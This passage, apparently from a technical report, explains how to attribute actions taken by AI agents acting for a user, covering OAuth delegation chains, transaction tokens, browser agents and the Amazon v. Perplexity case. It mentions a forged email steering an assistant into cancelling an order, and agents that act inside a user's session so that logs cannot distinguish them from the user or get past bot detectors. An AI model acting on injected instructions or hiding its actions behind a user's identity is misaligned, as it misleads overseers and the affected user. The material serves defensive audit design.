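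The mailbox permissions also show that a correct design can still leave no evidence. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Reveals Audit Gap for Delegate Send Actions* (2022) reported that Microsoft failed to generate some of the audit entries for both permissions for eight weeks in early 2022, which Microsoft attributed to a change in its logging. An investigator might therefore have found no audit entry for a message sent that February.

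### Asking the user to approve the agent by name

These mechanisms can produce a token with both names, but none ensures that Maya sees the assistant's name before it acts for her. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) object that token exchange has no built-in step for getting a user's consent in the browser and doesn't specify where the subject token comes from. They propose asking for consent by adding the agent to the ordinary authorization process that Maya went through in January.

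The design treats the client and the agent as separate parties. In Maya's example, the client could be the vendor's app on her computer, and the agent would be the assistant that works through it. The process below is from revision 02, the latest.

1. The assistant needs to act for Maya and passes its identifier to the app.
2. The app tries the request at the mail service, which refuses it. The refusal has the HTTP status code 401 if the app's token is missing or invalid, and 403 if the token's scope is too narrow. This reply is called a challenge, and it can list the scopes that the app needs.
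3. The app sends Maya's browser to the authorization server and puts the assistant's identifier in a field called requested_actor.
4. The server checks that it recognizes this identifier. It then shows Maya a consent screen with the app, the assistant and the requested scopes.
5. Maya approves, and the server returns an authorization code tied to her, the app and the assistant.
6. The app sends the code to the server along with an actor_token, which the assistant obtained earlier by authenticating to the server. The server checks that this token is valid and that its subject is the same assistant that Maya approved.
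7. The server issues an access token with Maya in "sub", the app in a client claim such as azp, and the assistant in "act". The app tries the mail service again with this token.

Step 6 prevents the app from getting Maya's approval for one agent and then using it for another. The three names in the final token would also help an investigator identify both the agent and the app it had worked through.

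The draft's overview of the protocol includes a consent screen, but the detailed rules state only that the server "MAY" display one, and that it "SHOULD" identify the agent. In IETF documents, "MAY" means optional, and "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reasons. A server could apparently follow the draft, skip the screen and still issue a token with an "act" claim. An investigator could not tell from the token whether Maya had seen the assistant's name.

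It is also unclear what name Maya would see. The agent in the draft's example token is called actor-finance-v1, which looks more like the name of a product version than of the instance working for one person. Maya could approve that name without knowing which instance would use her mailbox.

Senarath wrote revision 00 alone in May 2025. It used the field names requested_agent and agent_token and defined a new grant type for the exchange, whereas revision 02 uses OAuth's ordinary authorization code grant type. The mail service didn't issue a challenge in revision 00, so the client started the process when the agent needed access. Senarath and Dissanayaka introduced the new field names and the challenge in revision 01, dated 8 May 2025.

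Two of the things removed between revisions 00 and 02 would have been useful. The example token in revision 00 labelled the party in "act" as an agent, while the one in revision 02 gives only an identifier. Revision 00 also listed events that could trigger a token's revocation, such as the user withdrawing consent or someone disabling the agent's identity, and required servers to be able to check whether a token was still valid. In revision 02, the mail service is still expected to check for revoked tokens, but the list of triggers is gone.

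Senarath and Dissanayaka published revision 02 on 25 August 2025, and it expired in February 2026 without any working group adopting it. Its first page lists the OAuth group as its workgroup, but the IETF recorded it as an individual draft throughout. A company that builds on it now would be relying on a design that nobody maintains. Some of that work would still be useful, because the "act" claim comes from the token exchange standard, and a mail service can read the claim without knowing how the issuer chose its value.

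Auth0's *Agent Identity in Tokens* describes a product feature, now in early access, that gives a similar result. A customer links a registered client to an agent, and an ordinary login through that client then produces a token with the user in "sub" and the agent in "act". Tokens that the client later gets with a refresh token have the same structure, so the assistant's name would still be there in September. A service can also opt in to claims that label the user as "user" and the agent as "ai_agent". Auth0 takes these from the *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a later draft that aims to make "act" claims consistent.

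### What the issuer has vouched for

Suppose the mail service received the delegation token with the September email. The token's signature proves that the authorization server recognized Maya as the subject and the assistant as the actor, and that it permitted mail.send at this service until 10:00, but it does not prove that Maya wanted to cancel the order.

The assistant can use the same token to send a message Maya wanted and one she didn't. At 09:05 it might send a birthday greeting she dictated, and at 09:14 a cancellation prompted by a forged email. The token's claims would be the same both times, because the issuer set them before either message existed and the token can be reused until it expires. Naming the assistant on the consent screen wouldn't change this.

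The token doesn't prove that the assistant acted, either. Unless the issuer bound it to the assistant's key, a thief who copied it could send the cancellation, and the mail service would log the assistant as the actor. In the process Senarath and Dissanayaka describe, the app holds the access token and makes the requests, so the "act" claim shows that the app presented valid proof of the assistant's identity when it got the token. A faulty or dishonest app could then make requests the assistant never asked for.

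### Choosing how the agent should appear

A builder can have the agent act as Maya's delegate, impersonate her, or act purely as itself. The right choice depends mainly on whose work the agent is doing and what the receiving service can process.

Delegation suits most tasks that a user requests and that need the user's own data. The log can show both the user and the agent, and the agent's access can stay within the user's own permissions. Delegation takes more work to set up, because the authorization server has to issue a token that names both and the service has to record both names.

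Delegation is the wrong choice for work that no particular user requested. Suppose an employee at Maya's company sets up an agent to archive old orders every night and connects it through her own account. For as long as the job ran, the log would show her archiving orders through the agent at 3 a.m. If she left and the company closed her account, the job would probably stop.

Impersonation makes sense for an older service that accepts only one username. It requires no changes to the service, which may be decisive if nobody maintains it anymore. The authorization server should issue a narrowly scoped, short-lived token and record each exchange, including the assistant's identity and an identifier for the new token. If the old service or a gateway in front of it logs the same identifier, an investigator can match the two records.

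When a builder uses impersonation without such a record, the mistake may show up only as odd behaviour by the user. For example, Maya seems to send forty emails in a minute, or to cancel an order while she is on a plane. Her sign-in history can't show whether she or the agent acted, because Microsoft files an app's background token renewals under the user's own "non-interactive" sign-ins. Her account will have entries for times when she was asleep whether or not anything went wrong.

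An agent acting only as itself gets a token with its own name in "sub" and no user. Microsoft recommends this for scheduled tasks, monitoring, and email from the agent's own mailbox. If the cancellation had come from a mailbox in the assistant's name, even the supplier could have seen that software might have sent it.

This approach causes trouble when the agent is working for individual users. Suppose Maya's company gives one assistant permission to open every employee's mailbox and has it act as itself. Every log entry would then name the assistant, but as Auth0 explains, the service can no longer identify which user started the request. The approach also weakens security. In Microsoft's version, an administrator assigns the agent's permissions directly, without the limits that apply to delegated access. A forged email to Maya could then cause the assistant to open the finance director's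 mailbox, which it could not have reached with Maya's rights alone.

An agent that acts through its own Microsoft user account can still be mistaken for an employee, because the token's type is "user" in both cases. To tell them apart, the service has to check whether xms_sub_fct contains the value 13, which marks an agent's user account. Microsoft's audit logs also have an agentType field that distinguishes agents from other identities.

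One assistant can use different approaches for different jobs. Maya's assistant could search the supplier's catalogue as itself, read her mail as her delegate, and impersonate her only in the company's twenty-year-old ordering system. Before turning any of these on, the builder can run a simple test. Maya does something by hand, the assistant does the same thing a few minutes later, and a colleague who doesn't know the order tries to pick out Maya's entry in the log. If the colleague can't, an investigator won't be able to either.

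## Keeping both names through a chain of agents and services

A token that names both Maya and her assistant covers a call from the assistant to one service, but many jobs pass through several programs. Suppose that on 9 September the assistant cancels the order through the supplier's ordering system instead of by email:

1. The assistant gives the job to its helper, the sub-agent that deals with suppliers.
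2. The helper calls an order tool, a server that Maya's company runs so that agents can look up and change orders.
3. The order tool calls the supplier's order service, which another company runs.

Names can disappear at each of these calls. If the helper uses the assistant's credentials, the order tool logs Maya and the assistant, and nothing shows that the helper took part. If the order tool then signs in to the supplier with its own account, the supplier's log names only the order tool. The supplier couldn't tell whether a cancellation came from Maya, a colleague in purchasing, or an agent's mistake.

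### One cancellation, three tokens

Token exchange can preserve the names by adding an actor before each call. Before the helper calls the order tool, it sends the authorization server its own credential and the token it received from the assistant. The server issues a new token with the helper in the "act" claim and the assistant's entry nested inside the helper's. The order tool does the same before it calls the supplier. Without their scopes and expiry times, the three tokens might look like this.

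From the assistant to the helper:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "helper.vendor.example",
  "sub": "maya@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-4821@vendor.example" }
}
```

From the helper to the order tool:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "order-tool.company.example",
  "sub": "maya@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "helper-77@vendor.example",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-4821@vendor.example" }
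  }
}
```

From the order tool to the supplier:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.supplier.example",
  "aud": "orders.supplier.example",
  "sub": "maya@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "order-tool@company.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "helper-77@vendor.example",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant-4821@vendor.example" }
    }
  }
}
```

Maya remains the subject throughout. The outermost "act" entry identifies the current actor, which in the third token is the order tool. Each nested entry identifies the previous actor, so the assistant, which acted first, is innermost.

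The supplier can log all four names, but it may use only two of them, Maya and the order tool, to decide whether to allow the cancellation. Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The supplier can therefore check whether the order tool may cancel orders for Maya, but it can't base its decision on whether the helper may.

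This rule makes sense because the supplier can't check the earlier names itself. It verifies only the signature of the server that issued the token, and has nothing signed by the helper or the assistant. If an earlier actor's name could grant access, anyone who got a trusted party's name into the chain would gain that party's rights.

The rule also limits what the order service can enforce. Suppose the supplier wants a phone call before any AI agent cancels an order. The current actor is an ordinary tool server, and both AI agents come earlier in the chain, so the order service can record that they took part but can't refuse the request for that reason.

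### Rules for building the chain

The token exchange standard defines the nesting but leaves a lot open, including how to mark an actor as an AI agent and what a server must do with a chain it receives. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes stricter rules. The profile begins by separating three identifiers that existing systems often mix up:

| Field | What it identifies | In Maya's case |
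|---|---|---|
| client_id | The software's OAuth registration | The vendor's registration, which 40,000 customers share |
| sub | The party whose authority the token carries | Maya |
| act.sub (the "sub" inside "act") | The party using that authority now | assistant-4821 |

Many systems infer the actor from the client ID. Shared registrations already make this unreliable, and McGuinness adds that it also fails when requests pass through intermediaries or cross between companies. Under the profile, a server can't automatically treat the registered client as the actor or add an "act" claim merely because the client and the user have different identifiers. It needs a basis for the delegation, such as a validated actor token, a consent record or a policy rule.

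Each actor's entry also gains two fields:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "assistant-4821@vendor.example",
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

The "iss" field inside "act" shows which naming system the identifier belongs to, since two companies might use the same name for different agents. It doesn't show who issued the token. The "sub_profile" label, which is recommended but not required, gives the type of entity, such as "user", "service" or "ai_agent". A service that treats AI agents differently must treat an unlabelled actor as unclassified and should apply its stricter policy.

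When an authorization server issues the next token, it does one of three things:

- If there is a new actor, the server creates an outermost entry for it and nests the whole existing chain inside.
- If there is no new actor, it copies the existing chain exactly.
- If no delegation is involved, it leaves out "act".

The server can't edit or remove earlier entries. It must set a maximum chain length and reject any request that would exceed it, rather than shorten the chain. McGuinness recommends that systems working across companies accept at least four actors, and Maya's cancellation has three. If the assistant had started two helpers at once, each would have a separate token with its own chain, and an investigator would have to combine the two chains.

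Before adding the helper to the chain, the server must also check that the helper may act for Maya. A company-wide policy rule is enough to pass this check, so the chain doesn't show that Maya approved the helper.

The profile would also let the supplier enforce its phone-call rule by refusing to issue a token, before the order service receives anything. An authorization server may consider earlier actors when it decides whether to issue a token, provided it validates their entries too. McGuinness treats this as a local arrangement, so other companies' software may not support it.

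Revision 00 is dated 30 April 2026 and expired on 1 November. No later revision appears to have replaced it, and no working group has adopted it. Auth0 already uses some of its labels, but a company that wants to use the full set of rules would need its partners to agree to them.

### When an actor goes missing

A chain with a missing actor looks complete. If the supplier's token listed only the order tool and the assistant, an investigator couldn't tell from the token that a helper had acted between them. The investigator would find the gap only by comparing the token with the order tool's log, which recorded a call from the helper.

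McGuinness's ban on dropping actors addresses this directly, but it works only if every issuer in the chain complies, and the supplier has to trust that they did. Servers can advertise that they support the profile, so Maya's company could at least check for support before sending a request.

The ban doesn't help if the helper was never added to the chain. To become the new actor, the helper needs a credential that names it directly. A token that mentions it inside "act" is not enough. If a vendor lets its helpers borrow the assistant's credentials, the resulting chains will comply with every rule but omit the helpers.

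### What happens behind the tool server

The order tool might well use the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server that uses the protocol's authorization rules acts as an OAuth resource server. The helper presents a token issued for the order tool. If that token names both Maya and the helper, the order tool can log both.

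The protocol's July 2026 revision forbids the most obvious way of passing Maya's identity on, which is for the order tool to forward the helper's token to the supplier. Zuplo, an API management company, explains this ban on "token passthrough" in its glossary. The order tool must also accept only tokens meant for it. The ban is sensible because a forwarded token would identify Maya and the helper but not the order tool. But the order tool then needs a different token for the supplier, and the rules don't require that token to identify Maya.

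According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), the protocol's repository has an open request for explicit support for on-behalf-of token exchange, and companies currently improvise this step in their integrations. The July revision made six authorization changes, which Tabata reviews in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026). They cover matters such as finding the right authorization server, checking who sent a response, and requesting refresh tokens, but none carries the user's identity beyond the tool server.

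Many tool servers have therefore used one fixed credential. In *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, the blogger peteski22 (2025) looked at the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers from three companies. Grafana's took a service account token at startup, GitHub's a personal access token, and Stripe's a secret API key, so each running copy had a single identity at the service behind it. The blogger thinks this was reasonable, because no standard existed for passing on the user's identity and the alternative was to build OAuth into every server. Programs that run on the user's own computer were a separate case under earlier MCP rules, which directed them to take credentials from their environment instead of using the authorization process.

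A shared account is fairly easy to spot. Every cancellation from Maya's company appears at the supplier under one name, at all hours, whoever asked for it. If the credential is one employee's personal token, that employee seems to have made every request. The account also weakens access control, because the supplier can check only what the order tool is allowed to do. If the helper asks to cancel an order that Maya has no right to touch, only the order tool can stop it.

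Token exchange with nested actors fixes this if the supplier accepts such tokens. If the supplier doesn't, only the order tool's log links Maya to the cancellation, and everyone has to trust that log.

### Inside one company

The supplier's order service probably calls other programs, perhaps one for stock and another for refunds. It could exchange tokens before every call, but *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a simpler method for services within one trust domain.

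1. The order tool's request reaches the supplier's gateway with an ordinary access token.
2. The gateway sends this token to a transaction token service, along with details of the request.
3. That service issues a transaction token, which lasts for minutes at most.
4. Each internal program checks the token and passes it unchanged to the next.

For Maya's cancellation, the main fields might be:

```json
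{
  "aud": "supplier.example",
  "txn": "9f27-0914",
  "sub": "maya@company.example",
  "req_wl": "gateway.supplier.example",
  "scope": "orders.cancel",
  "tctx": { "action": "CANCEL", "order": "1187" }
}
```

The "txn" value identifies this transaction, so an investigator can match entries from different programs. The "tctx" field contains details that must stay the same throughout the transaction. If an attacker took over the refund program and changed order 1187 to 1188, the signature would no longer match. An ordinary access token with the scope orders.cancel would work for either order.

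The basic design is worse at showing who acted. The "req_wl" field identifies the program that requested the token, here the supplier's gateway. The required fields don't identify Maya's assistant, the helper or the order tool. They also omit the refund program, since it only passes the token along. A replacement token must preserve the chain of programs that requested earlier tokens, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues don't specify how.

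McGuinness's profile would add the "act" chain to these tokens. The IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) would instead add an "actor" field for the agent and a "principal" field for the person or system that set it to work.

A transaction token can also name Maya without requiring a token from her. An internal program may start a transaction on a schedule and name her as the user, in a statement it signs or even in unsigned data. The token service must authenticate the program and check that it may make such a request. An investigator would have to find out whether the transaction began with Maya's access token or with a program's claim about her.

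Revision 11 is dated 30 July 2026. The OAuth working group has reached consensus on the draft, which it was scheduled to send to the IETF's steering group in December.

### Across companies

A transaction token is valid only inside the supplier's systems, so it can't bring Maya's identity there in the first place. The IETF's Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, covers that step when the supplier already lets Maya sign in through her own company's identity provider. If the assistant called the supplier directly, it would work like this:

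1. Maya signs in through her company's identity provider, and the assistant receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends this statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the supplier's order service.
3. If company policy allows it, the identity provider issues an ID-JAG. This signed document names Maya, the client and the supplier's authorization server.
4. The supplier's authorization server checks the ID-JAG, applies its own policy and issues an access token.

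This lets Maya's company record the connection. When two applications connect through ordinary OAuth, the identity provider doesn't see that one has gained access to the other.

The ID-JAG always identifies Maya and the client, but not necessarily the agent. A client can include an actor token in step 2, but the draft doesn't define what the identity provider should do with it. The draft warns that a client could combine Maya's valid statement with an unrelated agent's token, making that agent appear to have more authority than it does. McGuinness's profile adds the missing rules for handling actor tokens. The OAuth group has adopted the ID-JAG draft but not finished it, and revision 04, from May 2026, was still current in October.

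In the three-call version, the order tool has an access token from the helper but no sign-in statement from Maya. It also could not reuse an ID-JAG that the assistant had obtained for another company, because each ID-JAG is valid at only one authorization server. It would need a more general method, which *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) provides. The order tool exchanges its token for a signed grant at its own company's authorization server, then trades that grant for an access token at the supplier's authorization server. This could produce the third token in the example if both servers preserve the actors.

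Identity chaining is the furthest along of the newer designs. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports that the IETF's steering group approved it over the summer, which puts it on track to become a Proposed Standard. The IETF's announcement mentions many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an identity server.

Both methods depend on the supplier trusting a server at Maya's company. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, considers two companies that have made no such arrangement. The supplier could look up the company's public keys automatically, but that wouldn't prove that the keys belong to the real company. Somebody has to establish that link once, and the companies can then rely on it for later requests.

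The supplier could also contact Maya's company to confirm each request. Reece would rather avoid this, because it adds delay, fails whenever the company's server is down, and lets the company see every time and place its agents act. But a supplier that relies on a stored list of cancelled permissions may miss a recent cancellation. Reece suggests setting a maximum age for the list and refusing requests once the list is older. The supplier still has to choose the limit, and a shorter one means more refusals when the connection fails.

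### When someone in the chain is dishonest

The order tool can't change the names in a token without breaking the signature, but it can misuse a genuine token. If the helper asked it only to look up order 1187, a dishonest order tool could exchange the helper's token for one that the supplier accepts and cancel the order. Every name in the supplier's log would be correct, but the log would make it look as if Maya, the assistant and the helper had all requested the cancellation, when none of them had. A dishonest issuer could also invent earlier actors, because the supplier checks only the issuer's signature.

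An investigator might notice that the helper's log contains a lookup at 09:14 and no cancellation, or no call at all. Two companion drafts would make some of these lies easier to detect:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Receipts*, has each issuer sign a receipt for the actor it adds. The receipts form a linked chain, so the supplier doesn't have to rely solely on the last issuer.
- McGuinness, in *OAuth Actor Proofs*, has each actor sign for its own participation and for the target it authorized. An issuer couldn't invent the helper's involvement without the helper's key.

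*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) offers a rival design with six variants. Three rely on declared chains and three on verified ones, and within each group the variants differ in how much of the chain they disclose. The level of disclosure matters to a company that doesn't want its suppliers to learn the name of every internal agent.

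Proofs would be the strongest evidence against an invented actor, but they may not expose the false cancellation. The helper did authorize a call to the order tool, so its signature would presumably still be valid. The supplier also has to trust that the helper's key belongs to the helper and that nobody has stolen it.

### When permission grows along the way

Authority should stay the same or shrink at each step. If Maya's assistant may read and cancel orders, it can give the helper permission only to read them, and the helper can't then give the order tool permission to cancel them. Reece calls this narrowing "attenuation".

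The false cancellation also breaks this rule, because a token for reading orders led to one for cancelling them. The supplier can't detect this, since it receives only the last token, and the nested "act" entries list names but not permissions. An investigator could find it by comparing the scopes at each exchange. Reece points out that token exchange gives the final service no way to verify that each step narrowed the permissions from the one before, so it has to trust the issuers' policies.

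Within one company, Tulshibagwale and colleagues require the token service to keep a transaction token's scope no wider than that of the token exchanged for it. If the service can't determine the original scope, it must refuse. In *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) aim to stop scope from widening over several steps by adding a delegation_chain claim, a verifiable record of each delegation. Their first version, from March 2026, was due to expire in September.

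Somebody has to decide whether one company's permission is narrower than another's, because signatures don't show what a permission allows. Maya's company might have a scope called orders.cancel while the supplier has only orders.modify, which also covers changing the delivery address. A mistake in that decision would widen the helper's authority even if every server followed the rules.

The scope also doesn't establish whether Maya is entitled to cancel this particular order. Reece wants services to act only if both the agent's authority and the user's own rights allow it. The supplier can check Maya's rights only if all three calls have passed her name along. Even then, the limits apply only to requests made with these tokens, so the assistant can bypass the chain if it also has Maya's password or an open browser session.

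## When the agent works inside the person's own session

Suppose that on 9 September the assistant opens the supplier's website in Maya's browser, where she is already signed in, instead of asking for a token. It finds order 1187 and clicks "Cancel order". The supplier's log lists Maya as the person who cancelled it. No authorization server took part, so nothing in the process could have added the assistant's name.

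Software that works this way is called a browser agent, or a computer-use agent if it can operate other programs too. South warns that such agents bypass all the usual controls on API access because they use the pages and buttons a company built for people.

### What the service receives

When Maya signs in, the supplier's website gives her browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends back with every later request. The website treats any request carrying that string as hers, and the browser attaches the string whether Maya or the assistant clicked the button.

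Something similar happens when an agent runs in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. Maya's computer may hold keys and saved logins for her employer's servers, and a program running under her computer account can usually read them.

| How the assistant works | What the service receives | What might still look different |
|---|---|---|
| It operates Maya's browser on her computer | Her cookie, from her usual device and network | The timing and pattern of the clicks |
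| It copies her cookie to the vendor's servers | Her cookie, from an unfamiliar machine | The network address and browser details |
| It runs in a terminal with her keys | A valid login with her key | The name of the program, if it sends one |

A session also lets the assistant do more than most tokens would. The January grant covered mail and a calendar, but a session on the supplier's website lets the assistant do nearly anything Maya can do there. The session has no scopes, and the supplier has no record that Maya let software use it. An investigator looking for the grant that covered the cancellation will find only the time Maya last signed in. The supplier also can't cut off the assistant separately, because ending the session signs Maya out too.

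In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) advises treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted. The advice is sound, but the supplier must still decide what to do with a cancellation that might have come from either the person or the agent.

### Agents that sign their requests

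The supplier could ask agents to identify themselves. Browsers already do this with a user-agent string, a short piece of text in each request that names the browser. But any program can send any string, so an agent can identify itself as an ordinary browser, and a scraper can identify itself as a respectable agent.

Web Bot Auth, a method under development at the IETF, replaces this claim with a signature. If the vendor ran the assistant in a cloud browser, it would work roughly like this:

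1. The vendor creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. The assistant's browser signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the website it is visiting, and it expires after a short time. The request also shows where to find the public key.
3. The supplier, or a company that filters its web traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
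4. The supplier decides whether to admit that vendor's agents, and to which pages.

A valid signature shows that someone holding the vendor's key signed a recent request to this website, but not that Maya asked for the cancellation or has any connection with the vendor. If the signature covers only the website's name, the order number could be changed without invalidating it.

The supplier would receive Maya's cookie and the vendor's signature in the same request. This combination resembles a delegation token, except that no authorization server has confirmed that the two belong together. If a forged email led the assistant to use a cookie stolen from one of Maya's colleagues, the cookie and the signature would both still be genuine.

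Signing is harder for an agent on Maya's own computer. The vendor can't safely put one private key on 40,000 customers' machines, since any customer could copy it and sign as the vendor. The vendor could give each installation its own key or sign the requests on its servers, but both take extra work, and a vendor that expects websites to block its agent has little reason to do either.

Payment companies are trying to add the missing permission. Loosemore describes early schemes that combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record. For Maya, the instruction might allow one purchase of up to $25 by Saturday, and the payment credential would fail for anything larger. A shop could then check the purchase against what she had approved. Loosemore thinks these schemes show the approach can work, but doesn't know whether it will carry over to benefits, health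 or housing. An instruction such as "appeal this decision if the appeal seems reasonable" is harder to express as a number than a spending limit is.

### Guessing from behaviour

If the assistant doesn't identify itself, the supplier can try to recognize it from how it uses the website. A detector might look at how the pointer moves, how evenly the clicks are spaced, or whether the visitor scrolls before pressing a button. An agent that sends a screenshot to a remote server before every step will probably pause in a way that people don't.

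Even a good detector would make many mistakes if agents are still rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the supplier has a million sessions a month and agents control 2% of them. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would flag 18,000 agent sessions and 9,800 human ones, so about 35% of the flagged sessions would belong to people. It would also miss 2,000 agent sessions. Loosemore's evidence suggests that agents acting alone are still uncommon. AI services sent far more visitors to US shops in July 2025 than a year earlier, but most of them were people who had used AI for research.

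The errors would also affect some people more than others. Someone who navigates by keyboard, dictates or uses other assistive software may produce unusual input, and a detector trained on typical customers could mistake that person for a machine.

A detector's accuracy can also fall after it goes into use, because an agent's vendor can add random pauses, change how the pointer moves, or switch to a faster model. The detector's supplier then has to collect new examples and retrain it. A test on last spring's agents is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would have classified a session in September.

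Maya and the assistant might also both act in the same session. She could look up the order herself, ask the assistant to cancel it, and then carry on browsing. A detector that gave the whole session one label would be wrong about part of it.

Detection can still help slow down suspicious traffic or decide when to ask for confirmation. It is weak evidence for attribution, because "probably automated" doesn't identify the assistant or the instruction behind the click. Loosemore points out that current bot defences can't determine whether a legitimate customer asked software to cancel a contract, which is what Maya's supplier needs to know.

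### Giving the agent its own login

A more reliable approach is to stop sharing the session. Maya's company could ask the supplier for a second login for the assistant, linked to the same customer account. The log would then show which login was used for each action, and the supplier could let the assistant view orders but not cancel them. Closing the second login wouldn't lock Maya out.

A separate browser profile offers less than this. It keeps its own cookies, so the assistant starts without being signed in to any website and can reach only those Maya opens for it there. This limits the damage from a hostile web page. But if she signs in to the supplier with her own account in that profile, the supplier still sees the assistant's actions as hers.

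In a terminal, the equivalent is a separate computer account with its own keys. Servers that accept logins by SSH, a common way to control a remote machine, can record which key each login used. If the assistant has its own key, an administrator can tell its logins from Maya's even when both use the same server account. This works only if neither can read the other's key. An assistant that can read the folder containing Maya's key can log in as her, and the server's log would not show the difference.

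A business supplier may offer several logins per customer, but many consumer websites expect one person per account and may prohibit automated use. A user who creates a second account to be transparent about the agent's activity could break the rules just as much as one who shares a password.

### Limits on the action itself

The supplier can also protect the cancellation without knowing who requested it. Loosemore's proposal, called Know Your Agent, combines checks on agents that identify themselves with limits on any consequential action. When a request arrives, the service would run three checks:

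1. **Who sent it?** The service checks the operator's digital signature.
2. **What did the person allow?** The permission must cover this exact action, and it must not have expired or been cancelled.
3. **Does it fit the service's own limits?** These include caps on spending, lists of allowed actions, and a fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt, which gives them a chance to challenge or undo the result. If the request fails, the service refuses it and gives a reason.

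Loosemore's diagram includes the rule "No signature, no entry", which works only on a channel reserved for agents. If the supplier applied the rule to its ordinary website, it would shut out people too. Loosemore accepts that many agents will arrive with no evidence, and in those cases the service has to rely on the third check and the receipt.

Maya's supplier might let anyone signed in to her account cancel an order worth less than $500. For a larger order, it could send a confirmation request to her phone and then wait a day before releasing the goods to another customer. If she got a receipt for a cancellation she didn't recognize, she could reverse it within that day. The same rules would protect her against a thief or her own careless click.

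The confirmation has to reach Maya by a route the assistant can't use. A box that asks "Are you sure?" on the same page is nearly worthless, because the assistant can click that as well. An emailed code is no better if the assistant reads her mail. A prompt that requires her fingerprint on her phone is much better evidence that she took part, although it doesn't prove that she read it carefully. (Asking too often creates its own problems, which depend on how people respond to repeated requests.)

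These limits suit actions that a service can delay or reverse, but they do little to protect information the assistant can read. If the assistant opens a confidential price list in Maya's session and sends it to a stranger, a receipt arrives too late to prevent the leak.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, has tested whether a service can keep such agents out. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court's opinion as reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

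Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's Comet logged in to customers' accounts, viewed products and began purchases without identifying itself. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025, after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed to keep Comet out.

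Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and on a similar California law. It argued that a customer's permission wasn't enough once Amazon had refused access. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even though users had voluntarily shared their credentials. Amazon also argued that Perplexity's servers played an active role because they directed the Assistant inside password-protected pages.

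Perplexity replied that its computers had never accessed Amazon's. It argued that the customer's browser did so and that the customer had asked for every action, so any intent to enter the protected pages was the customer's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

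The first ruling came on 9 March 2026, when District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems, and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained. But the Ninth Circuit paused the order in March before it took effect, so Comet could continue shopping during the appeal.

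The appeal judges found the question difficult. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On appeal, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The judges held that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason.

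The judges also considered that, if Perplexity's access was illegal as Amazon claimed, customers who used Perplexity might have committed a crime by helping it, according to the law firm WSGR. The CFAA is both a criminal and a civil law, and courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused.

The judges concluded that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they didn't have to decide whether it had authorization. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a user's permission overrides a service's refusal. The judges limited the decision to these two laws and this agent's design, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for harm the Assistant causes. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

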